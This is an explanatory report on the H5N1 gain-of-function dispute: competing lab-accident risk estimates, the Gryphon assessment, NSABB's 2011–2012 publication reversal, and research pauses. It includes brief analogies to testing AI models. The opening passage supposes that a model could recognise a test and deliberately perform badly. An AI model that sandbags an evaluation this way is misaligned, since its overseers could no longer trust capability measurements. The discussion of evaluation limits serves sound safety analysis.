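A good testing campaign is far more informative than a long list of standard prompts, but when an expert tries 100 prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last answer, testers have to count them as one trial. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models with known capabilities, but almost none report how often their procedures detect those capabilities. Even a good detection rate could mislead if the new model recognises the test and deliberately performs badly.

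### Two calculations of the H5N1 risk

In the H5N1 dispute, both sides multiplied probabilities. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) starts with four infections in US level 3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. It multiplies this rate by an estimated 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread around the world, which gives each laboratory an estimated 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year.

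They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, which gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article printed 2 million to 1.4 billion, the range that Selgelid later quoted, but the inputs do not support the figure of 2 million. With 17 million deaths, the lowest expected toll is about 2,000 a year, as the article reports, not 200.

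Fouchier started from a rate below 1 infection in 70,000 worker-years and divided it by ten to account for extra precautions, such as airtight cabinets and working in pairs. He then assumed that vaccination was 65% effective and antiviral drugs 80%, which lowered the estimate to about 1 in 10 million per worker per year. For ten workers, that is about one infection in a million years.

He also greatly reduced his estimate of the chance that an infection would spread. He started from the same 5% to 60% and divided by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would release less virus. He divided by another 100 because quarantine would reduce their contacts from about 100 people to one or none, and by 2 because the virus spread less easily between ferrets than human influenza does.

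| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier, for a laboratory with ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection each year | About 0.2% | About 0.0001% |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Combined chance each year | 0.01% to 0.1% | At most about 1 in 33 billion |

The highest estimates differ by a factor of roughly 40 million. A factor of about 2,000 comes from the chance of infection and a factor of 20,000 from the chance of spread. The two hundredfold reductions matter most, and both largely depend on the assumption that the laboratory notices the exposure in time to treat and isolate the worker.

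Fouchier's calculation multiplies the safeguards as if they failed independently, although one missed exposure could make several of them fail at once. If staff missed one exposure in ten, nobody would treat or quarantine that worker, though vaccination would still help a little. Even if treatment and quarantine worked perfectly in the other nine cases, they would reduce the risk of spread only tenfold, compared with the 10,000-fold reduction he calculated.

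Fouchier considers missed exposures unlikely because alarms and inspections would reveal faulty equipment. In their reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review in which most laboratory infections had no identifiable cause, which suggests that nobody noticed the exposures. They estimate that drugs and vaccination together would reduce transmission by a factor of 5 to 8, and only if staff detect the infection early and both work against the new strain. They also argue that Fouchier counts some safeguards twice, because many workers in the US accident record already had access to vaccines and treatment.

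Lipsitch and Inglesby's range has weaknesses too, as they acknowledge. They assume that the virus would spread among people as pandemic influenza does, and they do not account for the better containment in laboratories like Fouchier's. But the denominator in their infection rate is too large, which makes the risk look smaller. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, tried intermediate values and put the chance of a community infection that leads to a pandemic at 3 in 100,000, which is below Lipsitch and Inglesby's range but far above Fouchier's estimate.

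The evidence supports taking the risk seriously, but it cannot establish whether the annual chance is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Better records of exposures would narrow that range more than another estimate of how well quarantine works.

### What the Gryphon assessment could measure

The US government commissioned a much larger calculation. In 2015, NIH gave the policy-analysis company Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research on influenza viruses and coronaviruses, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The study took eight months.

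Gryphon's presentation in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016) divides the risk of an accident into three parts. Gryphon estimated the chance of an infection outside containment by tracing combinations of human mistakes and equipment failures. It then simulated whether the resulting outbreak would escape local control, and how many people would fall ill or die if it did. It multiplied the three results to calculate the risk. Where published data were lacking, the analysts interviewed laboratory workers, safety professionals and public health practitioners, and they ran the model many times with different inputs to reflect the uncertainty.

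The model was useful for comparing types of work. For example, Gryphon estimated that working with pandemic influenza strains at biosafety level 3 was about a tenth as likely to cause an infection as working with seasonal influenza at level 2. For avian influenza, making the virus more transmissible was the only change that increased the risk of a pandemic in the model. A reviewer could use such results to decide which projects needed closer attention.

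Gryphon could not rigorously estimate the absolute risk of gain-of-function research. Casagrande, who led the study, explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016) that most potential releases begin with human error. The analysts found very little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so they had to borrow figures from other industries. Much of this uncertainty cancelled out when they compared two viruses in the same laboratory. If workers make x mistakes a year, and each mistake causes an expected 2 deaths with one virus and 10 with another, the second is five times as risky whatever x is, although the expected number of deaths per year still depends on x.

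Later records confirm that human error is common in reported incidents, but they don't show how often laboratory workers make mistakes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019) attributes 86 of 128 incidents reported to NIH to human error. To estimate the error rate, analysts would also need to know how much work the laboratories did and how many incidents went unreported.

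A committee also cannot decide whether to approve a project from a relative risk alone. In one of Casagrande's examples, a changed seasonal influenza strain is two to three times as likely to escape local control and causes ten times as many deaths, so the risk is 20 to 30 times as high. This might be acceptable if the original risk was tiny, and Casagrande asks whether it should matter that somebody down the hall is working on a more dangerous natural virus. The break-even test requires the actual probability, which cannot be calculated from a ratio alone.

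The choice of comparison can change the apparent result. Gryphon's draft used the 1918 pandemic virus as its main benchmark. The revised version added the 1957 virus, because the 2009 pandemic had left many people partly immune to the 1918 strain. With the 1957 virus as the benchmark, increasing transmissibility hardly raises the risk, while increasing the death rate can raise it tenfold or more. Casagrande concluded that any such benchmark was arbitrary unless the authorities first agreed on the highest risk they would tolerate, which is a judgement about values.

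### Ferrets for people and test tasks for attacks

Ferrets are the usual stand-in for people in influenza research because they catch most influenza A viruses and develop similar symptoms. Belser, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the Ferret Model for Influenza Risk Assessment Studies*, found that results broadly agreed across 11 laboratories, although the experiments used few animals. But results that are consistent in ferrets may still not hold for people. *Viral factors in influenza pandemic risk assessment*, a review, considers ferrets the best available model but "not a true substitute for humans".

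Gryphon was more sceptical. It told NSABB that an increase in transmission between caged ferrets could not be converted into a specific increase in a human city. The spread of a disease depends on the virus, but also on people's existing immunity and how they behave once they hear of an outbreak, neither of which a ferret experiment measures.

The uncertainty affects the benefits of the research as well as its risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby illustrate this by supposing that only a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets are dangerous to people. The estimated risk then falls by three quarters, but public health officials who use the experiments to identify dangerous viruses in nature would be wrong three times out of four. A researcher who dismisses the risk because ferrets are poor predictors therefore cannot also promise better surveillance. Fouchier can still answer that the experiments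 reveal how viruses spread in general, a benefit that doesn't require ferrets to predict human pandemics.

Tests of AI models need substitutes for the dangerous task for a similar ethical reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that nobody can test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Testers can instead check whether the model answers multiple-choice questions about the relevant science, or run a trial in which people attempt a difficult but safe task with and without its help.

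The meaning of a test result depends on how the task relates to the real attack. If the task is an easier part of the attack, a model that fails even when performing at its best probably cannot manage the whole, but a model that passes might still fail at the harder parts. Passing a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence of danger, because an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and a way to recover from mistakes. Passing a task that is as hard as the attack and requires the same skills is alarming, though failing it is only mildly reassuring.

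Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest that researchers should extend their conclusions to a dangerous task only if performance on the safe one explains more than 25% of the variation in results on tasks they can test. This would be better than choosing tasks by intuition, but it could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers would also still have to assume that the relationship holds for the attack, which they can't test.

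### The chance that the argument is wrong

When an argument yields an extremely low probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger than that probability. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in a 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*, which Lipsitch and Inglesby used against Fouchier's estimate.

Let q be the chance that the argument is seriously flawed. The total probability of disaster is then

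(1 − q) × (probability if the argument is sound) + q × (probability if it is flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the harm occurs is then one in a million, which is 1,000 times larger than the original estimate. Even if the researchers added safeguards that cut the estimate to one in a trillion, the total risk would barely change.

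Such a flaw could occur at many points in Fouchier's calculation. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it is right and a 1% chance that the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 1 in 10,000 a year. The combined risk is about one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's estimate. A reviewer would have to be almost certain of every step in Fouchier's argument to justify using his figure of 33 billion years.

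Even if the argument for a small estimate fails, the danger may still be tiny, and somebody has to estimate how large it would be in that case. A critic who simply assumes a high number can make any project look dangerous. The critic's calculation might also be wrong, although an estimate of 1 in 1,000 has much less room to be too low than one of 1 in 33 billion.

For the same reason, more AI testing has limited value. Suppose a model never succeeds in 3,000 trials, which suggests a success rate of at most 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the testers failed to bring out its real ability and that its true success rate is 20%. That possibility alone adds 1 percentage point to the expected success rate. Another 30,000 trials with the same method would hardly reduce this estimate, whereas checking the method with a positive control might reduce it a great deal.

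Reviewers can also ask for a second argument that reaches the same conclusion by a different route. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. This protection disappears when the arguments share a source of error. For example, Fouchier and his critics both relied on the same US accident reports, so unreported infections would make both estimates too low.

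## The 2011–2012 dispute over publishing the H5N1 papers

The US government first had to decide what to do about the ferret experiments before either side had published its estimate of the accident risk. In autumn 2011 it asked NSABB whether two journals should print the results. In November the board advised the journals to leave out the key details. Four months later it reviewed revised versions of the papers and advised publishing both.

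The board's second review was a reconsideration, in which the same body decides a matter again, usually on new evidence. It was not an appeal, because the government requested it rather than the losing party. By then the board had more information and fewer options, and its members disagreed about which of these had changed the result.

### Two manuscripts and the first recommendation

Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted its paper to Science, and a team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, had submitted one to Nature. Both papers described H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, although Kawaoka's virus was much less virulent. Until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could acquire this ability in mammals, so the results were an important warning about what might happen in nature.

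NIH had paid for both projects. In 2006 it had convened a panel of experts, who made it a priority to study how bird flu might begin to spread between people. One member later recalled that the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published in Nature.

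Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on NSABB, writes in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIH. HHS then asked the board for advice. Under its *Charter* (2012), the board gives advice "as requested", so it depended on somebody else to notice the problem.

Eight board members received the manuscripts on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the board soon joined them. Over five and a half weeks, the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board's acting chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, told a London meeting covered in Science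 News' *Designer Flu* that the board had reviewed six earlier papers and had never asked for more than minor changes.

Keim (2012), in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, told a Senate committee that the board's members unanimously opposed full publication but split over whether to recommend redacted versions. The members who voted against redaction therefore presumably wanted to publish even less.

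In January the board explained its reasons in an article that appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). It considered the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of full publication. One member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, had been uneasy about censoring a paper but came to think that the experiments were too easy to repeat. Another, the public health researcher Michael Osterholm, argued that the journals could print the details later, but that nobody could take them back once they were printed.

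HHS accepted the advice and passed it to the authors and journals, who agreed to follow it although they had no legal duty to do so. Science set a condition, however. According to Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, the journal wanted the government to supply a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who needed them. Officials started work on one. Meanwhile, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such research.

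### The World Health Organization's meeting

On 16 and 17 February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers. Most were influenza researchers, and some came from countries where H5N1 was circulating. The group read the full and redacted versions under tight security, heard from both teams, and agreed that redaction was "not viable".

The WHO report explains that the teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. It also states that health laboratories around the world urgently needed the details to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but that nobody had a practical way to send the details confidentially.

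These reasons are not fully consistent. If specialists could easily reconstruct the missing details, those in health laboratories could too, and redaction would hinder surveillance less than the group supposed. The practical objection was stronger because it did not depend on anyone's view of the danger.

The Geneva group wanted the authorities to explain the research to the public and review the safety and security issues it raised before the papers were published. The organisers had asked participants to find practical solutions and leave the wider social questions for another meeting. WHO and NSABB reached opposite conclusions partly because they were answering different questions.

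Two weeks later Fouchier told a public meeting in Washington that people had misunderstood his results. He said the virus spread less easily than seasonal influenza and had not killed any ferret that caught it through the air. At the same meeting Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded both teams, announced that NSABB should review revised manuscripts. Cohen (2012) contacted seven members of the board for *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*. Several promised to keep an open mind, but all seven said that, at first sight, the new information had not changed their views.

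### A presumption in favour of publication

The board met at NIH on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) begins its findings with the general rule that the board "strongly supports the unrestricted communication of research information", with two exceptions. The first is when somebody could directly misuse the information to create a "significant and near-term risk" to public health or safety. The second is when the risks of misuse are "so significant that no amount of potential benefits can justify the risks".

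This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a paper. The majority therefore needed to find only that Fouchier's paper did "not appear" to enable near-term misuse, not that it was safe. Keim later said that even the 12 members who voted for publication were uneasy about how dangerous the virus might be. If the researchers had been required to show that misuse was unlikely, the same unease might have led to the opposite recommendation.

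The exceptions are also hard to meet. Suppose a paper would help a hostile group build a weapon, but only after ten years of work. The first exception requires a near-term risk, so it would probably not apply, however many people the weapon might kill. The second has no time limit, but it requires a risk that no benefit could justify. Under the break-even formula, a large enough benefit justifies any finite risk, so a board that compared expected values could never use this exception. It makes sense only for people who consider some disasters unacceptable whatever the benefit.

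The board's wording varied. On the day of the vote it also issued a one-page statement, NSABB (2012), which left out the second exception and replaced "near-term" with "immediate". A danger that would take a year to develop might count as near-term but not as immediate.

The members also weighed risks against benefits. In their January article, they had explained the first decision by saying that the harm exceeded the benefits, and the March statement reported that new information had changed the "risk/benefit calculation". The presumption would have mattered most to a member who found the risks and benefits nearly equal.

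### What the majority and the minority found

All 18 members who voted supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's, and the NSABB published both groups' reasons.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Were the data "immediately enabling"? | No. As written, the papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. | Yes, in Fouchier's paper. The virus spread through the air and appeared to be as pathogenic as its natural parent. Kawaoka's data were less enabling. |
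| Would they help surveillance? | They might help health officials to recognise dangerous strains and plan vaccines, although the idea needed more research. | Wild viruses might evolve differently, so the data could distract attention from more important changes. Existing surveillance was too slow to catch a pandemic strain before it spread. |
| What would withholding them cost? | Other countries might think the United States was keeping back health information, which could damage cooperation on influenza. | Cooperation was essential, but publication was unlikely to deliver its full benefits soon. |

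The two groups disagreed most sharply over the first question, even though they had read the same manuscript. The question was difficult partly because lethality depends on how an animal catches the virus. Fouchier's virus killed ferrets that received very large doses directly, but not those that caught it from other ferrets. An animal infected through the air may receive a much smaller dose, so its survival does not show that the virus has become weaker. Too few ferrets were infected this way to rule out a high death rate.

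The minority had the better argument on surveillance, at least for the near future. The majority wrote only that the data "may" help and conceded that scientists had not yet validated the idea. But this weakness was not decisive, because the rule did not require anyone to prove a benefit before publishing.

The minority did not directly answer the majority's point about cooperation. Influenza surveillance depends on countries sending virus samples abroad, and in 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's members had agreed on how to share the samples and their benefits. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw the proposed redactions as a way to withhold information from them. A government that felt cheated might stop sending samples even if the missing details were of no use to it. But the same argument would apply to restricting almost any paper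 on a disease of poorer countries, however dangerous its contents.

The majority attached conditions to Fouchier's paper. It asked for scientific clarifications and warned against adding any information that would help someone make a highly pathogenic virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Both groups wanted the government to create a secure way to share sensitive results with people who needed them.

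In April the head of NIH, Francis Collins, announced that he and the HHS secretary agreed with the recommendations. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) cited the value of the information for surveillance and repeated the majority's view that it did not appear to enable direct misuse. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's on 21 June, after a separate Dutch review under export-control law. That review later led to litigation.

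### Why the board changed its advice

The board's official explanation was that it had received additional information. Little of this seems to have come from new experiments. Fauci told Cohen that the exercise was "overwhelmingly less about new data" than about making sure people understood the old data. The board did see unpublished evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild, which persuaded the majority that the papers could be useful for surveillance. It did not describe that evidence, so outsiders could not judge how much weight it deserved.

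The clarifications about Fouchier's virus probably mattered more, because the majority's first finding depended on them. They did not persuade David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. He saw no data that made him doubt the virus could spread between mammals, and none showing it was less virulent than the natural strain.

The members also heard a classified briefing from intelligence officials. Keim could not reveal its contents, but he testified that many members came away thinking that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have undesirable political consequences. The risk to weigh against the benefits of publication is the amount that publication adds. If the chance of an attack with such a virus were 1 in 1,000 with the details withheld and 1.1 in 1,000 with them printed,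 publication would add only 1 in 10,000. The biodefence expert Richard Ebright, who opposed the research itself, similarly told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that much of the information was already public and that the rest would probably leak.

It also mattered that the board had lost its preferred option. Collins told the members that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. According to Scientific American, it became clear that they could only recommend publishing Fouchier's paper in full or not at all. Another member, the geneticist Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details "and no agency was willing to take it on".

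A member could therefore have changed their vote without changing their mind about the danger. Someone who thought redaction was best, full publication second best and complete suppression worst would have voted for redaction in November, then for full publication in March, when redaction was no longer available. At least some members were in roughly this position, since Keim and several others said after the vote that they would still have preferred controlled access.

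That cannot be the whole explanation, because members who could no longer choose the first option still had to choose between the other two. The six dissenters opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. Those who supported publishing it may have been persuaded by the clarifications, the briefing or the likely damage to cooperation. On the first day of the meeting, the government had also issued a new policy requiring earlier review of such research, and the board wrote that this had informed its advice. The policy may have reassured members that publishing the two papers would not set a precedent, though it could not make the papers themselves any safer.

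Pressure is the hardest influence to measure. The board's first recommendation had displeased the researchers, the people who would not get the data, and the officials who had to devise a system for sharing it. WHO's group had publicly contradicted it. NIH also funded many of the board's members, and one of them, the virologist Michael Imperiale, admitted he had thought about the risk of offending his funder. He said he had followed his conscience in supporting publication of both papers. Fauci called the idea that his institute would punish members for their votes "preposterous".

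The board's reversal most likely had more than one cause. It gave up redaction because there was no workable system for sharing the details, and the new assessment of the virus and the risk of misuse helps explain why most members then chose publication over suppression. But nobody published a separate vote on each question, so it is unclear how many members had come to think the hazard was smaller.

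### Osterholm's complaint about the meeting

On 12 April Osterholm, who had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's, sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board. He believed that officials had designed the agenda and list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". The letter soon leaked, and CIDRAP News, which is published by the centre Osterholm directs, reported its contents in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012).

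His main objection was that the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar work, so the board's decision would affect their research. He also complained that nobody working on frontline H5N1 control had tested the claim that the data would help surveillance, and that nobody had presented evidence on the data's use for vaccines. He described the classified briefing as one of the most incomplete he had heard, partly because it left out the risk that irresponsible scientists might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories.

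MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues* quotes a passage in which Osterholm saw a government bias towards finding a way "to get us out of this difficult situation", though he did not accuse the government of a "sinister motive". He also disclosed that Fouchier had told the board about another result that was not in the manuscript. He expected the same argument to begin again when Fouchier tried to publish that result.

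*NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012) summarised Patterson's reply letter of 25 April. She wrote that she had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from Osterholm, nor any record of the experts he said he had tried to get invited. She added that officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance and control, and that many members had told her the briefing was "thorough and helpful". On technical expertise, she answered that the board itself consisted of experts chosen for their ability to give impartial advice.

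Her reply is convincing on the agenda, since Osterholm had a chance to object to it and apparently did not. It is weaker on conflicts of interest. The board's members had less at stake in the outcome than the invited influenza researchers, but few had the same specialist knowledge, so they needed outside witnesses. If those witnesses all had a stake in publication, even an impartial board could hear only one side. Influenza researchers dominated the WHO meeting, so it had the same weakness.

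Other dissenters shared some of Osterholm's concerns. Ehrlich said Osterholm's letter raised "very valid points". Relman thought that the process had been unbalanced and that he had too little time to assess new data that no independent scientist had reviewed. The members had two hours to read the revised manuscripts in silence before the presentations began.

Patterson also denied that the board had reversed itself, saying that it had reviewed new manuscripts. This is accurate but does little to answer the complaint. The board had advised against printing the experimental details in November and in favour of printing them in March, and it explained in its statement what had changed its assessment. It owed the public that explanation whether or not the manuscripts had been revised.

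### What Fouchier told different audiences

In *Science versus Spin* (2012), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman accused Fouchier of making his virus sound terrifying when he wanted attention and fairly harmless when publication was in danger.

Sandman listed Fouchier's statements about the virus in chronological order. In September 2011, a newspaper at a conference in Malta quoted him as saying that the virus was "as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus". In November he told a reporter from Science that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". New Scientist reported that it had killed ferrets that caught it from animals in other cages, and ABC News reported in January 2012 that all 40 exposed ferrets had died. Sandman found no attempt by Fouchier or his institution to correct either story. At the public meeting in Washington on 29 February, Fouchier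 said that the virus "spreads poorly" and did not kill ferrets infected through the air.

Fouchier replied that many quotations in the press were "simply wrong". He said both the original manuscript and the Malta talk had made clear that ferrets infected through the air became ill but did not die. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reported that Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, also wanted the published version to make this clear.

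The evidence against Fouchier is stronger on how easily the virus spread than on whether it was lethal. Two publications quoted him in September likening its spread to that of seasonal influenza, and he said the opposite in February. He did not respond when Cohen asked him about the discrepancy. On lethality, the strongest evidence against him comes from Imperiale, who had read the original manuscript and said in March that it had given board members the impression that "aerosol transmission is also lethal". His account carries some weight because he favoured publication. But the original manuscript remained secret, so outsiders could not check whether it was misleading or merely unclear.

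Sandman blamed other experts as well as Fouchier. He noticed that experts' positions on publication tended to match their opinions on three unrelated questions: whether the virus would affect people as it does ferrets, how many mild human cases doctors miss, and whether the 1977 epidemic came from a laboratory. Experts who judged each question separately should sometimes have reached a mix of answers, but Sandman seldom met anyone who had.

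If expert witnesses have each chosen their facts to fit a conclusion, a review body learns little more from hearing ten of them than from hearing one on each side. The board could have asked specialists to answer factual questions in writing before they knew which answers would favor publication, but after months of public argument it would have struggled to find any who didn't know.

### How well the reconsideration worked

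The second review had strengths. The board questioned the authors in person, reportedly for two hours in Fouchier's case, which let its members correct a misunderstanding about the virus that might otherwise have decided the matter. They considered the papers separately and treated the less dangerous one differently. They also published the minority's reasons, which helped later readers understand the dispute much better than a vote count alone would have.

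The main fault of NSABB's vote was that it combined the question of whether the hazard looked smaller than it had in November with the question of which remaining option was best. A separate vote on each would have shown whether the board had changed its assessment or had run out of alternatives. In its findings, the board urgently called for a system of controlled access, but it did not explain that the lack of one had ruled out its original solution.

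The same problem had undermined the first recommendation. In November the board chose an option that depended on a system nobody had built, and left the government to find out that the system was impractical. A conditional recommendation would have been more useful with a deadline and instructions for the journals in case officials missed it. The board might then have had to admit in November that it could only choose between publication and suppression.

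Confidence in the outcome was also weaker because NIH had funded the experiments, managed the board, and had its officials organise the meeting. Ehrlich later proposed replacing NSABB with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget, set its own agenda and limit the role of the agency that funded the research. She also thought secrecy had damaged the board's reputation, because members could not correct false reports without breaking confidentiality.

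The procedure had mixed results by the tests set out earlier. It was slow, since Kawaoka's paper appeared almost seven months after the board first received it and Fouchier's more than eight. The researchers and journals followed advice they were free to ignore, but the first recommendation angered most of them and the second left several board members dissatisfied.

Later work has clarified some of the disputed facts but has not shown that either group was right about publication. Gryphon's warning about extrapolating from ferrets to people undermines confident predictions on both sides. Whether the papers enabled misuse depends partly on how hard the experiments are to repeat. PRI (2016) published an argument that technical experts alone cannot judge this, because misuse also depends on the skills and intentions of possible attackers. Reviewers would need social scientists and a more critical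 use of intelligence to assess those skills and intentions.

No second review could have solved the problem of timing, because by October 2011 the viruses existed, Fouchier had described his findings at a conference, and outside reviewers had read the manuscripts. The board could recommend what the journals should print, but it was too late to ask whether the experiments were worth doing or whether safer experiments would have answered the same question.

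In 2004 a National Academies panel listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved special scrutiny, and Keim counted at least two of them in the H5N1 work. In 2007 NSABB recommended guidelines for identifying such projects early and plans for communicating their results. Scientists resisted additional rules, and the government did little until the dispute forced it to act.

The policy issued during the March meeting required federal agencies to review proposals involving the pathogens and toxins on its list, which included H5N1. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, concludes that the policy would have caught both projects at the proposal stage. An agency could then have asked for changes, arranged in advance how the team would communicate its results, or refused funding. But Epstein notes that the policy held research that might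 cause a pandemic to no higher standard than research with less severe risks. It also let the funding agency judge its own projects without requiring independent review.

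## Pauses and funding bans while a hazard is unresolved

NSABB's advice concerned two finished papers and did not stop anyone from doing similar experiments. The researchers made a separate decision to halt that work themselves. Since 2012, scientists or the US government have halted disputed gain-of-function work three times, although nobody had shown that it would cause harm.

| | Voluntary pause | Funding pause | Suspensions under Executive Order 14292 |
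|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it | 39 influenza researchers | The White House | The president, through NIH and other funders |
| Scope | Experiments on the spread of H5N1 | Work expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Work with any disease-causing agent or toxin that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes |
| Planned length | 60 days | Less than a year | Until a new policy takes effect |
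| Actual length | January 2012 to January 2013 | October 2014 to December 2017 | From May 2025; still in force in September 2026 |
| Exemptions | No formal system | 10 of 21 projects | NIH refused to consider requests |
| What ended it | The researchers' own decision | A new federal review framework | Nothing yet, as of September 2026 |

### The researchers' own pause

Virologists agreed to a voluntary pause of 60 days, but it lasted more than a year, according to KPBS's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017), a National Public Radio report. They resumed work in January 2013. A month later, the US government issued two documents with new policies for work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

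A voluntary pause can start at once, because nobody needs legal authority or an enforceable definition. But it binds only the people who join, and those who want to do the experiments decide when to restart. The 60-day limit was not based on any evidence. It ran out in March 2012, the month NSABB reconsidered the papers, but the pause continued for another ten months. When work resumed, neither Fouchier nor his critics had published the estimates of accident risk compared earlier, so those estimates cannot explain why it resumed.

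### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In 2014 US government laboratories had accidents with anthrax, avian influenza and smallpox. The accidents suggested that even leading laboratories made serious mistakes, although none involved gain-of-function experiments. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments while advisers reconsidered the risks and benefits.

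The U.S. Government's (2014) announcement covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause MERS and SARS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. Officials therefore had to predict only what an experiment would do to a virus, not how likely the virus was to escape. In a FAQ that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said that contract work had stopped and that it was asking scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Computer modelling and tests of natural viruses could generally continue.

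NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects and asked them to assess whether the pause applied. At least one order seems to have been too broad. KBIA (2014) reported that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, an influenza researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told NSABB that her order had also stopped surveillance of circulating viruses. The government said in its November answers that such surveillance should continue unless it involved making a virus more dangerous.

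The head of the funding agency could release a project from the pause early by determining in writing that it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Researchers first had to persuade the agency's staff, who decided which cases to send to the head. Scientists trying to adapt the MERS virus to mice, so that they could test vaccines and drugs, soon succeeded. At a public meeting in December, they argued that the changes would probably make the virus worse only for mice. This convinced Inglesby, one of the most prominent critics of the H5N1 experiments. The researchers learned the next day that NIH had approved their requests, according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014).

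That argument was mostly about the scope of the pause, not urgency. The pause covered the MERS work because its definition referred to mammals, which include mice. In practice, the exemption corrected a definition that was broader than the concern that led to the pause.

By 18 December NIH had released five MERS studies and two influenza studies and had not refused any request, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014*. Three years later Collins said the pause had stopped 21 projects in all, 10 of which eventually received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. If NIH counted studies and projects in the same way, seven exemptions came in the first two months and only three in the next three years.

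Fouchier did not apply for an exemption. He asked the government to define the experiments of concern more precisely so he could continue the rest of his work. He also predicted that any calculation of risks and benefits would end in "a judgment call by someone, somewhere". Casagrande reached a similar conclusion after leading the assessment that NIH commissioned during the pause.

The government had planned to spend six months collecting advice and three more writing a policy. NSABB took until mid-2016 to finish its recommendations, about 20 months after the pause began. White House guidance followed in January 2017. On 19 December 2017, HHS issued the P3CO framework, under which a department-level panel would review the riskiest proposals, and NIH lifted the pause after 38 months.

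The 2014 announcement said the pause would last until a new policy was adopted. Researchers had a clear event to wait for, but nobody was required to determine whether the experiments were safe or dangerous. The announcement also let officials, who lost nothing by being late, decide how long the pause lasted.

Critics of the research gained a formal review process, which Lipsitch called "a small step forward" in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Inglesby would have preferred to see the framework working before the pause ended. Collins did not consider the change particularly significant, since NIH had been assessing and funding some of these studies all along.

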